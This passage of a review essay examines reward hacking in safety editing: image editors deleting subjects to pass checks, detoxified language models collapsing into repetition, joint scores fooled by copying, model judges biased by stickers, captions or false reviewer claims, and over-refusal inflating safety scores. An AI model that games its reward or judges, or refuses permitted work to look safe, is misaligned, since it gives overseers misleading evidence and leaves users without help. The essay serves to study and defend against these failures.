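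Universal Guidance and FreeDoM did much worse. Both push the unfinished picture along the gradient of a CLIP-based score. Universal Guidance lost the subject in 60 of the 240 edits, and FreeDoM in 39. This fits a hypothesis Hong and colleagues mention, that methods using a reward's gradient are more prone to hacking, though the methods also differ in other ways. SEGA's figures are identical to those for one attempt, so either it had no effect here or the table contains a mistake.

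Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses parts of the generator's original attention, preserved the most but completed fewer edits than a single ordinary attempt.

A separate test on existing pictures shows this trade-off. The editor adds noise to a picture and then removes it while following the new description. At a noise strength of 0.3, the result stayed close to the original, but only 13.6% of edits succeeded. Raising the strength to 0.9 increased the success rate to 51.9%, but LPIPS outside the edited area rose from 0.098 to 0.307.

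Context lost is a useful but lenient measure. It only checks whether there is a bicycle in the picture, even if it is a different one. A safety editor that replaced the man in his kitchen with another man would lose no context by this definition.

### Writing down what must appear, go and stay

*Rubric-CEPR* (Thawkar, Patle and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of requirements to choose training examples for an editor. A planning model writes an instruction for each picture and lists what the result must show, must not show and must preserve. For "isolate the red shirt", the result must show a complete shirt, must not show the person or the background, and must preserve the shirt's appearance, so deleting the person is the right edit here.

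The editor then makes four candidates, and a fixed set of checks scores them with the reward

$$R=G\sqrt{EP}.$$

$E$ combines the checks on the requested change, including whether the old state is gone, and $P$ combines the checks on preservation. $G$ is 1 if every applicable check and the combined score reach their own thresholds, and 0 otherwise. Thawkar and colleagues added the gates because a geometric mean still lets a high score partly offset a low one.

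They tested the scoring on 210 pairs, each with a stronger and a weaker edit of the same picture. Multiplying all the component scores picked the stronger edit in 36.7% of pairs, which is worse than chance. For changes of action, such as making someone sit down, it was right 13% of the time. The product gave too much weight to preservation and penalised large changes that the instruction required.

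Multiplying the execution and preservation scores can favor the weaker edit whenever one score varies more than the other. Suppose a good edit scores 0.58 for execution and 0.80 for preservation, and an edit that changes too little scores 0.52 and 0.95. The weaker edit has the higher product, 0.49 to 0.46, even though the small difference in execution may determine whether the edit does what was asked. Thawkar and colleagues' reward picked the stronger edit in 84.8% of pairs, but in only 60% of those that involved removing an object.

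Unchanged, corrupted and wrongly edited pictures received between 0.39 and 0.60 on a single combined score. The gates rejected all of these pictures, but they also rejected about half of the valid edits.

Rejecting half of the good repairs is reasonable when collecting training examples. If no candidate passes, the program skips the picture, so strict gates mainly add computing time. A live safety editor with the same gates would also reject half of its good repairs, and it would have to show the user something else.

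The best passing candidate for each picture became a training example for the editor. The editor's score on ImgEdit rose from 4.36 to 4.60, while simpler self-training without the gates reached 4.45. The two methods also differed in other ways, including the number of candidates, so the gates may not account for the whole difference.

The main run trained mostly on isolating objects, and the score for that task rose from 3.41 to 4.26. One of the task's checks was for a clean background, which a blank white frame would pass perfectly. A second check, that the object is complete, should reject the blank frame. The gates tested on the 210 pairs included a yes-or-no question to a vision-language model, but the main run left that question out. Without it, the gates let through 4.8% of the corrupted pictures.

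### A more accurate preservation score

Better rules for combining scores don't help much if the preservation score is unreliable. In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to score only preservation. It receives the instruction and the original and edited images, writes out its reasoning, and gives a score from 0 to 25 for how well the edit kept what should have stayed the same.

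During training, the model learns from reference scores and from two "teachers", slowly updated copies of itself that receive extra information. One receives matching close-ups from the two pictures, which make small changes easier to spot. The other receives the close-ups and the full pictures, so it can also judge whether a change was part of the requested edit. After training, the model receives only the full pictures.

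The teachers can be wrong too. If a teacher assigns probability $q(s)$ to each score $s$ and the reference score is $y$, the training program replaces its probabilities with

$$q^{*}(s)\propto q(s)\,e^{-\lambda\left((s-y)/25\right)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring the average squared error down to 0.01. That corresponds to an error of about 2.5 points out of 25. The program also ignores a teacher whenever its advice would make the model's scores less accurate.

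The table shows how often each judge agreed with people about which of two edits preserved more, followed by results for the editor Qwen-Image-2.1 when trained with that judge as the reward. The last three columns measure preservation on three benchmarks, and higher is better.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with people | GEdit-Bench v1 | GEditBench v2 | KRIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
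| None (original editor) | – | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| FIRM's judge | 53.7% | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| PreserveReward, smaller model | 80.6% | 8.95 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| PreserveReward, larger model | 84.7% | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |

After training with FIRM's judge, the editor preserved slightly less than before. The test counts a tie as a mistake unless people also rated the two edits equally, and FIRM's scale probably produces many ties because it has only five values. This may be why the judge's score of 53.7% looks close to guessing.

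A judge that agrees with people more often doesn't necessarily train a better editor. The judge RationalRewards agreed with people 65.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for EditScore-7B. But the editor trained with RationalRewards scored 8.47 on GEdit-Bench v1, while the one trained with EditScore-7B scored 8.93.

The bigger problem is that all three benchmark columns measure only preservation, so an editor that returned every picture untouched should get excellent scores. Li and colleagues show examples of their editor making the requested edits, but they report no execution score after training. They also don't say whether they combined the preservation reward with one for execution, which is the first thing to check given what happened to Zhao and colleagues' editor.

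### Keeping the training inside the edit area

Another approach uses a mask during training to keep the editor from experimenting with the background. GRPO compares versions of an edit that usually start from different noise across the whole image, so their backgrounds differ too. A version can then get a high reward because its background happened to come out well, even if the edit was poor.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization for Flow-Based Image Editing*, vary the noise mainly inside the mask. Each version starts from

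$$\epsilon^{(i)}=\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\epsilon^{*}+\alpha\,\delta^{(i)},$$

where $\epsilon^{*}$ is noise shared by all the versions and $\delta^{(i)}$ is fresh noise for each one. The mixing weight $\alpha$ is larger inside the mask and close to zero outside it.

They also add a reward for attention, the mechanism that links words in the instruction to parts of the picture. The reward is the average attention inside the mask divided by the average over the whole picture. This discourages the instruction from affecting the background, but it doesn't directly penalise changed pixels there. The reward also doesn't measure what the editor paints, so they use it alongside an ordinary reward for editing.

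The table shows results for FLUX.1 Kontext. The match with the description covers the edited area, while PSNR and LPIPS cover the background.

| Training | Match with description | Background PSNR | Background LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.027 | 24.585 | 0.071 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 21.560 | 24.380 | 0.075 |
| Ordinary GRPO, attention reward | 21.548 | 24.880 | 0.064 |
| Noise varied inside the mask | 21.572 | 24.950 | 0.060 |
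| Noise varied inside the mask, attention reward | 21.588 | 25.532 | 0.052 |

Ordinary GRPO improved the edits but slightly damaged the backgrounds. The full method kept the improvement and preserved the backgrounds better than before training, although the typical pixel error fell only from about 5.9% of the brightness range to 5.3%. People also preferred its results. In 800 comparisons between several editors, they chose the trained version of Qwen-Image-Edit 23.0% of the time and the original 12.8%.

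The finished editor doesn't need a mask to edit a photograph. Ouyang and colleagues note that its edits can still affect the background, especially edits that involve lighting or reflections.

As with ReVision's box, the background measures can't detect a subject that vanishes inside the mask. Ouyang and colleagues also compare the edited area with a correct result, and that similarity rose from 0.818 to 0.830. But 1,331 of their 2,465 test edits asked the editor to remove something, so making the subject disappear was correct in more than half of the test.

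## The same failure in text: detoxified output that is empty or broken

Text detoxification means rewriting an offensive sentence politely, or changing a language model so that it stops producing harmful text. The compliance check is usually a classifier that labels text as toxic or safe. An empty string passes, and so does the word "car" repeated fifty times. A cheerful remark about the weather also passes, even if the task was to tone down an angry complaint about a late bus.

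### "Car. Car. Car."

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in language models edited for safety. Knowledge editing changes selected weights in a trained model, using one example at a time. DINM, the main method the paper tests, compares the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe inputs to decide which weights to change. Researchers usually judge the result by running attacks (prompts designed to draw out harmful answers) and counting how many replies a classifier labels "safe".

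In one attack, a user asks for a plan to hack a cash machine. A good reply is a refusal with an explanation. A model edited to detoxify it may instead produce "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which also counts as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification.

They built a detector for it that works on tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The detector flags a reply if one token dominates it, if repeated sequences of tokens make up most of it, or if it ends in a loop of nearly identical tokens.

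Researchers edited six models with DINM and tested each on 50 attacks, and unsafe replies almost disappeared. But after editing, Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition, so nearly all of their apparent improvement was an artefact of broken output. Qwen2-7B was the only model without noticeable repetition, and its improvement looks real. In a separate test on 100 English attacks, human annotators found 88 unsafe replies before editing and 3 afterwards.

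The 50-attack test used a high learning rate, so each editing step changed the weights a lot. Stronger edits generally gave fewer unsafe replies but more repetition, so tuning the method for safety alone tends to select settings that break the model. Dong and colleagues instead minimised "failures", which they define as unsafe and repetitive replies together. For the three models that broke down, they chose a learning rate ten times lower. Even so, applying up to ten edits in a row brought back severe repetition in Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

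They don't trace how the repetition starts, but it may come from how language models generate text. A model picks each token from a set of probabilities that depend on everything written so far. A mild edit makes the opening words of a refusal more likely, but a drastic one can damage the weights so badly that a single token becomes the most likely choice in almost any context. Each repetition then becomes part of the context for the next choice.

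Training on a reward can cause a similar collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that a model trained only to maximise a reward should ideally put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. If the empty string has the best non-toxicity score, the ideal model never writes anything. They also describe a better target for a strict rule such as "never swear":

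$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,b(x).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $b(x)$ is 1 for acceptable text and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the original probability of producing acceptable text. Suppose only 10% of a model's replies to some attack are acceptable, and one reply in a million is "Car. Car. Car." Under this target, the unacceptable replies vanish and the broken one rises to one in 100,000. So removing harmful text doesn't require breaking the model, but getting close to the target is difficult.

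### Broken text that doesn't repeat

A repetition detector takes little compute and works in many languages, but the rules above wouldn't catch an empty reply, a jumble of unrelated words or a fluent sentence on the wrong subject. Some researchers therefore use a model as a judge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) instructs its judge to look for any kind of gibberish but not to count a coherent refusal. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) has its judge label replies "safe", "unsafe" or "invalid". The "invalid" label covers replies that aren't natural sentences or are irrelevant to the question, so it should also catch the remark about the weather.

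Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, trained the language model GPT2-XL on detoxified text and had it continue toxic passages 25 times each. Among 63,625 continuations, empty ones rose from 723 to 1,073, and those with one to ten tokens rose from 2,182 to 4,713.

That is about one extra short or empty continuation per passage. This is probably too few to explain much of the main result, a drop from 42% to 18% in the share of passages with at least one toxic continuation. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model hasn't collapsed, and their numbers support them, though readers can check this only because they included the table of lengths.

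### Multiplying three scores

When the task is to rewrite a given sentence, researchers can compare the output with the source. The standard joint score does this for each of $n$ sentences and averages the results:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{STA}_i\times\text{SIM}_i\times\text{FL}_i.$$

STA, or style transfer accuracy, measures whether the new sentence is non-toxic. SIM measures how close the new sentence's meaning is to the source, usually by turning both sentences into vectors and comparing their directions. FL measures fluency.

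The example below uses a sentence from a 2025 detoxification competition, "What a f\*\*k is this about?" The scores are invented.

| Output | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sentence deleted) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Lovely weather today." | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "What a is this about?" | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| "What is this about?" | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
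| Untouched copy | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Deleting the sentence wins on the first measure and comes last on the product. (In practice, a similarity model turns even an empty string into a vector, so the program may need a special rule to give it zero.)

As with image rewards, multiplying the scores stops an excellent one from making up for a terrible one, but the multiplication should come before the averaging. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) showed this in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* with a fake system for making sentences more or less formal. It copied 40% of its inputs and replaced the rest with random sentences in the target style. When they averaged each measure over the whole test and then combined the averages, the fake system scored 58.9, slightly higher than two real systems, which scored 58.7 and 58.5. When they multiplied the measures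 for each sentence before averaging, the fake system scored 7.3 and the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

The fake does well on averages because its copies raise the similarity score and its random sentences raise the style score, though hardly any single output does well on both. An image editor could do the same by returning half its photographs unchanged and replacing the other half with a picture of a mountain lake. Its separate averages for compliance and preservation would both be mediocre instead of terrible, even though it had not successfully repaired any of the photographs.

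### A baseline that only deletes words

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that competition. The organisers' baselines included one that removes every word on a list of obscenities and one that returns the input unchanged. The first column of numbers covers nine languages, and the others cover English only.

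| System | Joint, nine languages | Joint, English | STA | SIM | FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.885 |
| Top-ranked team | 0.685 | 0.734 | 0.948 | 0.861 | 0.893 |
| Delete listed words | 0.536 | 0.473 | 0.826 | 0.882 | 0.663 |
| Untouched copy | 0.475 | 0.353 | 0.533 | 0.892 | 0.739 |

In English, deleting words scores higher than the top team on similarity. It loses mostly on fluency, because removing a swear word often leaves the sentence ungrammatical, as in "What a is this about?"

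A joint score penalizes copying much less if one of its factors gives copies partial credit. In Amharic, the untouched copy scored 0.461, more than the top-ranked team's 0.446, partly because the competition's style score gives at least partial credit unless the output is more toxic than the input. Krishna and colleagues used a yes-or-no verdict for style, and on their formality test a system that copied everything scored only 4.2 out of 100.

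Aggressive detoxification still loses meaning. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) reports that its final system reached a style accuracy of 0.922, compared with 0.802 for a baseline, while similarity fell from 0.844 to 0.604.

A classifier that reacts mainly to particular words makes deleting them look more effective than it is. *DSCD* (2025) reports lower detoxification scores when GPT-4o replaced such a classifier as the judge. This failure is closer to the pixel trick than to the grey frame, because the harmful meaning can remain after those words are gone.

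### Refusing everything

A chatbot can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, just as an image editor can by declining every photograph. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know", which would be harmless but useless. Human raters had rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive answers to harmful questions, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

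A safety classifier can't detect needless refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless question is safe text, so a classifier is right to label it "safe". Researchers instead measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down, using questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from ten public tests in August 2026. The models refused few questions from the classic over-refusal tests, so a good result on one of those tests is weak evidence that a model rarely over-refuses. Jordan also logged blocks by the providers' own classifiers separately from the models' refusals. These blocks are just as annoying to the user, but retraining the model wouldn't remove them.

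Over-refusal also affects agents. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of workplace agents, models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have stopped. Counting only harmful actions would miss the first kind of error.

One way to penalise blanket refusal is to combine both error rates. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, uses

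$$\frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T+(1-O)},$$

where $T$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and $O$ is the share of harmless ones. A model that refuses everything has $T=O=1$ and scores zero. But a model that tosses a coin for each request scores 0.5, which sounds respectable for a system that ignores what people ask, so the two rates should appear next to the combined score.

### Where text is easier to check

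Text and image edits can fail in the same basic way, but it is easier to measure what survived in text. A reader can compare two sentences and say whether they mean the same thing. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) describes a collection of 16,600 pairs of original and detoxified sentences that native speakers judged this way, answering yes or no. Competitions can also supply a human rewrite to compare against. "What is this about?" is almost the only sensible rewrite of its source, whereas the naked man in his kitchen could be dressed in many different outfits. A photograph also contains far more that might need to stay, including his face, his pose and the tiles behind him, and no caption lists all of it.

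Deletion is also often easier to notice in text than in images. A photograph of a man in a kitchen can still look flawless after an edit removes the man, but removing a word from a sentence can make it ungrammatical. A fluency score may then detect the deletion even when the similarity score barely changes.

This advantage applies only when there is a source sentence to preserve. The question about hacking a cash machine has no polite version for the reply to match, so Dong and colleagues could test only whether the reply was safe and coherent. The reply "Car. Car. Car." doesn't help the user commit the crime, but it also doesn't show that the model has refused, and a model this badly damaged may fail on ordinary questions as well.

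The competition also left out many of the hardest sentences. An annotator went through 3,488 candidates to get 600 Japanese examples, and rejected most of the others because the whole text was toxic, which left nothing to preserve. For French, the organisers used a language model to screen out sentences it classified as impossible to detoxify, which removed about half of the most toxic ones. Deleting such a sentence may well be the right edit, but the joint score can't measure whether a detoxifier deletes sentences only when it should.

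## When the preservation measure is itself fooled

An edit can fool a guardrail metric just as it can fool a compliance check. In *FASTER*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to add sunglasses to a picture. They adjusted the picture to raise its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. The score rose from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different method produced plainly visible sunglasses and scored 0.271.

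A program that keeps the higher-scoring picture would keep the one without sunglasses. A pass mark wouldn't help either, because any mark low enough to accept the picture with them would also accept the failed edit.

### Raising the score without making the edit

Zhou and colleagues' system trains a small network for each photograph and each request. The edited pictures it aims for follow the distribution

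$$\pi_s(y)\propto p_{\text{pre}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|y-s\|^2+\beta\,r(y)\right),$$

where $s$ is the latent of the original, $y$ the latent of the edit, $r$ the reward and $p_{\text{pre}}$ the image generator's own distribution. The $\alpha$ term penalises distance from the original, so the objective already includes preservation. But, like LPIPS, it penalises necessary changes as much as needless ones. Many faint changes that each nudge the CLIP score may well cost less than a pair of dark lenses.

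The method that worked uses the generator instead of CLIP. It adds noise to the picture and compares the generator's predictions under two descriptions, one with sunglasses and one without. The difference between the predictions gives the direction for the edit. In a test on a picture of a puppy, this worked best with heavy noise. With little noise, it tended to produce small blemishes instead of sunglasses.

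The CLIP score rose when real sunglasses appeared, so it contains some information about the request. It became misleading once a program searched for pictures that maximised it. A CLIP score is therefore better evidence when the editor was not trained on it.

### Measures kept out of training

For each task, Zhou and colleagues therefore report both the target measure, which the editor optimises directly, and held-out measures, which play no part in the optimisation. Hong and colleagues also tracked several kinds of measure while training their generators.

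A held-out measure can reveal reward hacking because it has different faults from the target measure. A real improvement to the picture should raise both scores, but an edit that exploits a quirk in the target measure may raise only the target score.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues optimised ImageReward, a model of human preference, with different reward strengths and for different numbers of steps. At moderate strengths, more steps raised ImageReward, and the held-out measures recovered or stayed high. At the greatest strength, ImageReward rose little, while a second preference model, the CLIP score and an aesthetic score all got worse as training continued. Someone watching only ImageReward might have concluded that the extra steps were harmless. The test used only three pictures and one run per setting, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

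Held-out measures can also rank the same method very differently. In the main test of style transfer, the editor had to match the style of a reference picture, as measured by features from a CLIP network. Of seven methods, it came first on that target and on a held-out similarity score that also uses CLIP, but sixth on similarity measured by DINO, a separate vision network. The results for editing faces don't fit the obvious explanation that CLIP-based measures share faults. There the target was the CLIP score, and the editor came first on ImageReward but sixth on HPSv2, which is itself a tuned version of CLIP.

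None of the published held-out measures compares the edited picture with the original. Zhou and colleagues recorded LPIPS and CLIP similarity to the original for every image, but left both out of their tables. A held-out measure can reveal a deletion only if it depends on the subject. An aesthetic score, for example, could stay high even if the edit removed the man from his kitchen.

A held-out measure also loses its value if developers use it to choose settings. Picking the best of fifty versions by a held-out score is best-of-n selection, which favours versions that happen to benefit from the score's faults.

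### Is it still the same subject?

The usual way to check that a subject survived is to turn two pictures into vectors and compare them. CLIP-I uses CLIP's image encoder for this, and DINOv2 uses a network trained on images without captions. Lu, Lian and colleagues examined both measures in *Does FLUX Already Know How to Perform Physically Plausible Image Composition?* (2025) while building a system that inserts an object from one photograph into another.

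They compared their results with those of AnyDoor, an earlier system that tends to paste the object in almost unchanged. In a set of example pairs, the AnyDoor pictures looked less realistic and less consistent with the subject, but CLIP-I and DINOv2 scored them higher. An object placed underwater or in shadow should change colour and brightness, and these measures can penalise that change. DreamSim, a distance designed to match human judgments of similarity, was the only one of four measures that consistently ranked the better picture higher.

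Their full results support DreamSim less strongly. Fifty volunteers ranked the output of 13 methods for realism and for how well each kept the subject. The last column below is calculated from the published averages over two benchmarks. A value of 1 would mean that a measure ranks the methods exactly as the volunteers did.

| Measure | AnyDoor's rank | ObjectStitch's rank | Rank correlation with volunteers |
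|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 4 | 12 | – |
| CLIP-I | 1 | 6 | 0.77 |
| DINOv2 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| DreamSim | 3 | 5 | 0.70 |

With 13 methods, the differences between the correlations are too small to matter. All three measures rank ObjectStitch, another insertion system, far higher than the volunteers did. The volunteers also judged realism, which none of the measures is meant to capture, so their ranking is a slightly imperfect test. But the evidence that DreamSim is better comes from chosen examples, and the averages don't show an advantage.

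A safety editor's output can score as similar to the original because of the wrong part of the picture. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (2026) warns that CLIP-I and DINO scores often rise when the background, colours, lighting or pose match. In a repaired photograph, nearly all of these should match, because the editor is supposed to leave them alone. If it swapped the man for a similar-looking stranger in the same pose, the score could stay high. If it smudged his face, the kitchen around him would still match. Comparing only the part of the picture that contains the man should help, though putting clothes on him would also lower that score.

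Exact copying is the other weakness. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026), which studies video generators that are given a picture of a subject, points out that an identical copy gets the highest possible similarity. It found that the models with the best conventional scores also tended to gain most from copying. This held for CLIP, DINO, a measure designed to capture identity and a pixel comparison. A better identity measure therefore wouldn't stop an untouched photograph of the naked man from getting a perfect score.

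Lu and colleagues didn't test pictures with the subject missing, so DreamSim's success with shadows and water is weak evidence that it would detect the removal of a small figure.

### Model judges and a sticker

Unlike a similarity score, a model judge can follow a written instruction to look at the subject, but its rating can also depend on things unrelated to the edit. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges on 1,196 edited pictures in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* Each judge used scales from 1 to 10 to rate how well an edit followed the instruction, how good it looked and how well it preserved other details.

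They then added 13 cues that were supposed to leave the edit's quality unchanged. Some altered the whole picture, for instance by raising colour saturation by 20% or adding a watermark reading "Reference Image". Others added a caption stating the instruction, a red box around the edited area, or a small sticker away from it. Two changed only the text given to the judge, for example by adding that previous reviewers had rated the edit very highly. The last swapped the order of two pictures in a comparison.

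Huang and colleagues checked their changes to the pictures by measuring how similar each picture was before and after, and by asking three models, one of which was also among the five judges, whether the edit itself had changed. As a placebo, they re-saved pictures with nothing added. They also blurred or undid some edits to test whether the checking models would detect the damage. People then inspected 30 examples of each cue. Only one cue, a magnified inset of the edited area, looked doubtful, and the researchers left it out of their overall counts.

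The table shows the average change in rating, from the lowest to the highest of the five judges.

| Cue | Following the instruction | Preserving details |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that reviewers liked it | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
| More saturated colour | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| Watermark | −0.29 to +0.02 | −0.36 to +0.19 |
| Caption | 0.00 to +0.39 | −0.07 to +0.46 |
| Word from the instruction across the top | −0.67 to −0.17 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
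| Sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.71 to −0.45 |

I would discount the right-hand column for the sticker. The sticker covers up to 4% of the picture and wasn't in the original, so a judge that lowers the score for detail preservation is arguably correct. The human checkers were told to ignore such overlays and consider only the requested edit, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't settle this point. The drop in the left-hand column is harder to justify, because a sticker elsewhere in the picture doesn't affect whether the editor followed the instruction. The false claim about reviewers is the clearest evidence of bias, since the picture didn't change at all.

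Some ratings were also noisy. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings changed by at least 1.5 points on average when the picture was only re-saved, so a gate that required a 7 from this judge would accept or reject many edits by chance.

Comparing two edits side by side didn't remove the problem. Swapping their order reversed 60.9% of Qwen 3.5's choices, while repeating the same question reversed only 10.5%. Gemini was the most consistent judge, making the same choice after about 90% of swaps. A common remedy is to ask in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. For Qwen, this left 31% of the pairs, and Qwen agreed with people on only 37% of those.

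Huang and colleagues told the judges that 90% of people preferred the picture that people had actually rejected. Every judge's agreement with people then fell, by 19 to 29 percentage points. An image editor can't normally change its judge's instructions, but it can paint words into a picture. Captions raised some ratings, so it's worth watching for added text during training.

Among the deliberately damaged edits, GPT-4o mini, one of the checking models, detected 83 of 93 that were blurred but only 3 of 93 that were completely undone. Gemini detected 91 and 88. A developer who tested GPT-4o mini only on blur would think it a reliable check, yet it might accept a picture in which the man's new clothes were gone. NudeNet's false alarms over armour and puppets also show that a detector's reliability depends on the images it is given.

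### Checking one picture or comparing two

If developers know how a generator goes wrong, they can check for that fault directly. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, did this while training FLUX.2, a large open image generator. They reviewed 205 failures of an early trained version and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt specified another style.

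A model judge can find garbled writing by looking at one picture, so the judge only has to say whether the picture is free of it. Excess realism is harder to judge from one picture, so the judge also sees a second, which the frozen base model made from the same prompt, and says which is more photorealistic. The judge compares the two pictures in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

As with garbled writing, a judge can usually spot blur, such as a smeared hand or a flat grey patch, without seeing the original picture, though a comparison would help if the photographer had intended a soft focus. If an edit removes a man from a kitchen, the empty kitchen shows no defect, so the judge needs the original to notice that he is missing. The judge also has to be asked about the man, because asking which kitchen is more photorealistic wouldn't reveal the deletion.

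An editor's output is best compared with the original photograph. A generator's output can be compared with the base model's picture, even if that picture shows a naked man, because the comparison only checks whether both pictures contain a person. It fails if the base model also left the person out.

The prompt can also provide information that a single picture lacks, namely what should appear in it. Ban and colleagues turn each prompt into a checklist averaging 18 questions about this. Unlike the questions in the SafetyPairs checklist, these are linked, so if the answer to "Is there a man?" is no, questions about his beard and posture automatically count as failed too. If five of 18 questions depended on the man, deleting him would lower the score by 28%.

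They needed such a list because generators trained only on human preference became worse than the base model at including what the prompt asked for, and the gap grew with training. With one of the two preference rewards they tried, the pictures stayed at least as attractive as the base model's throughout. Training on the checklist alone washed out detail, and the resulting pictures won only 37% of comparisons with the base model's.

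### A veto that adds no reward

Ban and colleagues use the checks for known faults to cancel credit. If $z$ is a picture's preference score after rescaling, so that the average is zero, and $v$ is 1 when a check finds a fault, the new score is

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0).$$

If a picture has garbled writing, the veto lowers a score of 1.2 to 0 but leaves a score of −0.5 unchanged. Passing the check adds nothing to the score, so training doesn't push the generator towards pictures made to satisfy the check. The model trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the base model, against 52.6% when the checks were added to the total as ordinary rewards instead.

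The veto didn't improve the overall result by itself, since the version trained without any checks won 64.2% of its comparisons. The version trained with the veto did win more often on clean text and faithfulness to the prompt. Averaging the weights of the two versions gave a win rate of 66.0%. These figures come from single runs.

A safety trainer could use the same rule to cancel a picture's compliance credit when the subject is missing, but that wouldn't be enough. In the opening example of the kitchen photograph, the rule would reduce the credits of the grey frame, the lake and the empty kitchen to zero, but the re-clothed man would still have a lower credit of −1.7. Training would also need a reward for keeping him, like the one Ban and colleagues' checklist gives for things named in a prompt.

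### When more measures help

The table gives the likely results of five checks on bad edits of the kitchen photograph, based on how the checks work. Nobody has run this test.

| Check | Man deleted | Clothed stranger in his place | Man smudged | Man still naked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity classifier | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| CLIP score for "a man in a kitchen" | Probably caught | Missed | Uncertain | Missed |
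| CLIP-I or DINO similarity to the original | Missed if he was small | Often missed | Uncertain | Missed |
| One-picture check for blur | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Comparison with the original for missing people | Caught | Missed | Uncertain | Missed |

A second nudity classifier would do nothing about the empty kitchen, whereas the comparison for missing people would catch it.

Even two checks for the same fault help only as far as their mistakes differ. Suppose each one wrongly accepts 10% of bad edits. If the mistakes are independent, both accept the same bad edit 1% of the time. If the mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, the rate is

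$$0.1^2+\rho\times0.1\times0.9,$$

which is 5.5% at $\rho=0.5$ and the full 10% at $\rho=1$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that judges built from related data and designs often share mistakes, so extra judges add votes without adding as much information. Ban and colleagues' system carries some of this risk, since the same base model underlies their own preference reward and the judge that runs all their checks.

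Averaging has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the mean of several reward models approaches the ideal result as the number of models grows, provided their errors cancel out on average. If the models share a bias, training approaches the result that the bias favours. Huang and colleagues' five judges showed a similar pattern. Naming the model that made an edit raised some judges' ratings and lowered others', and the median hardly moved. The sticker lowered every judge's ratings, and the median fell too.

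Combining measures can still be worthwhile. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained inpainters on the preferences of several reward models with different biases in brightness, composition and colour, and averaging their choices worked better than using any one model. But training also exploits any mistakes the measures share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models judged a language model as it learned to solve maths problems. The language model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the score the group gave it kept rising.
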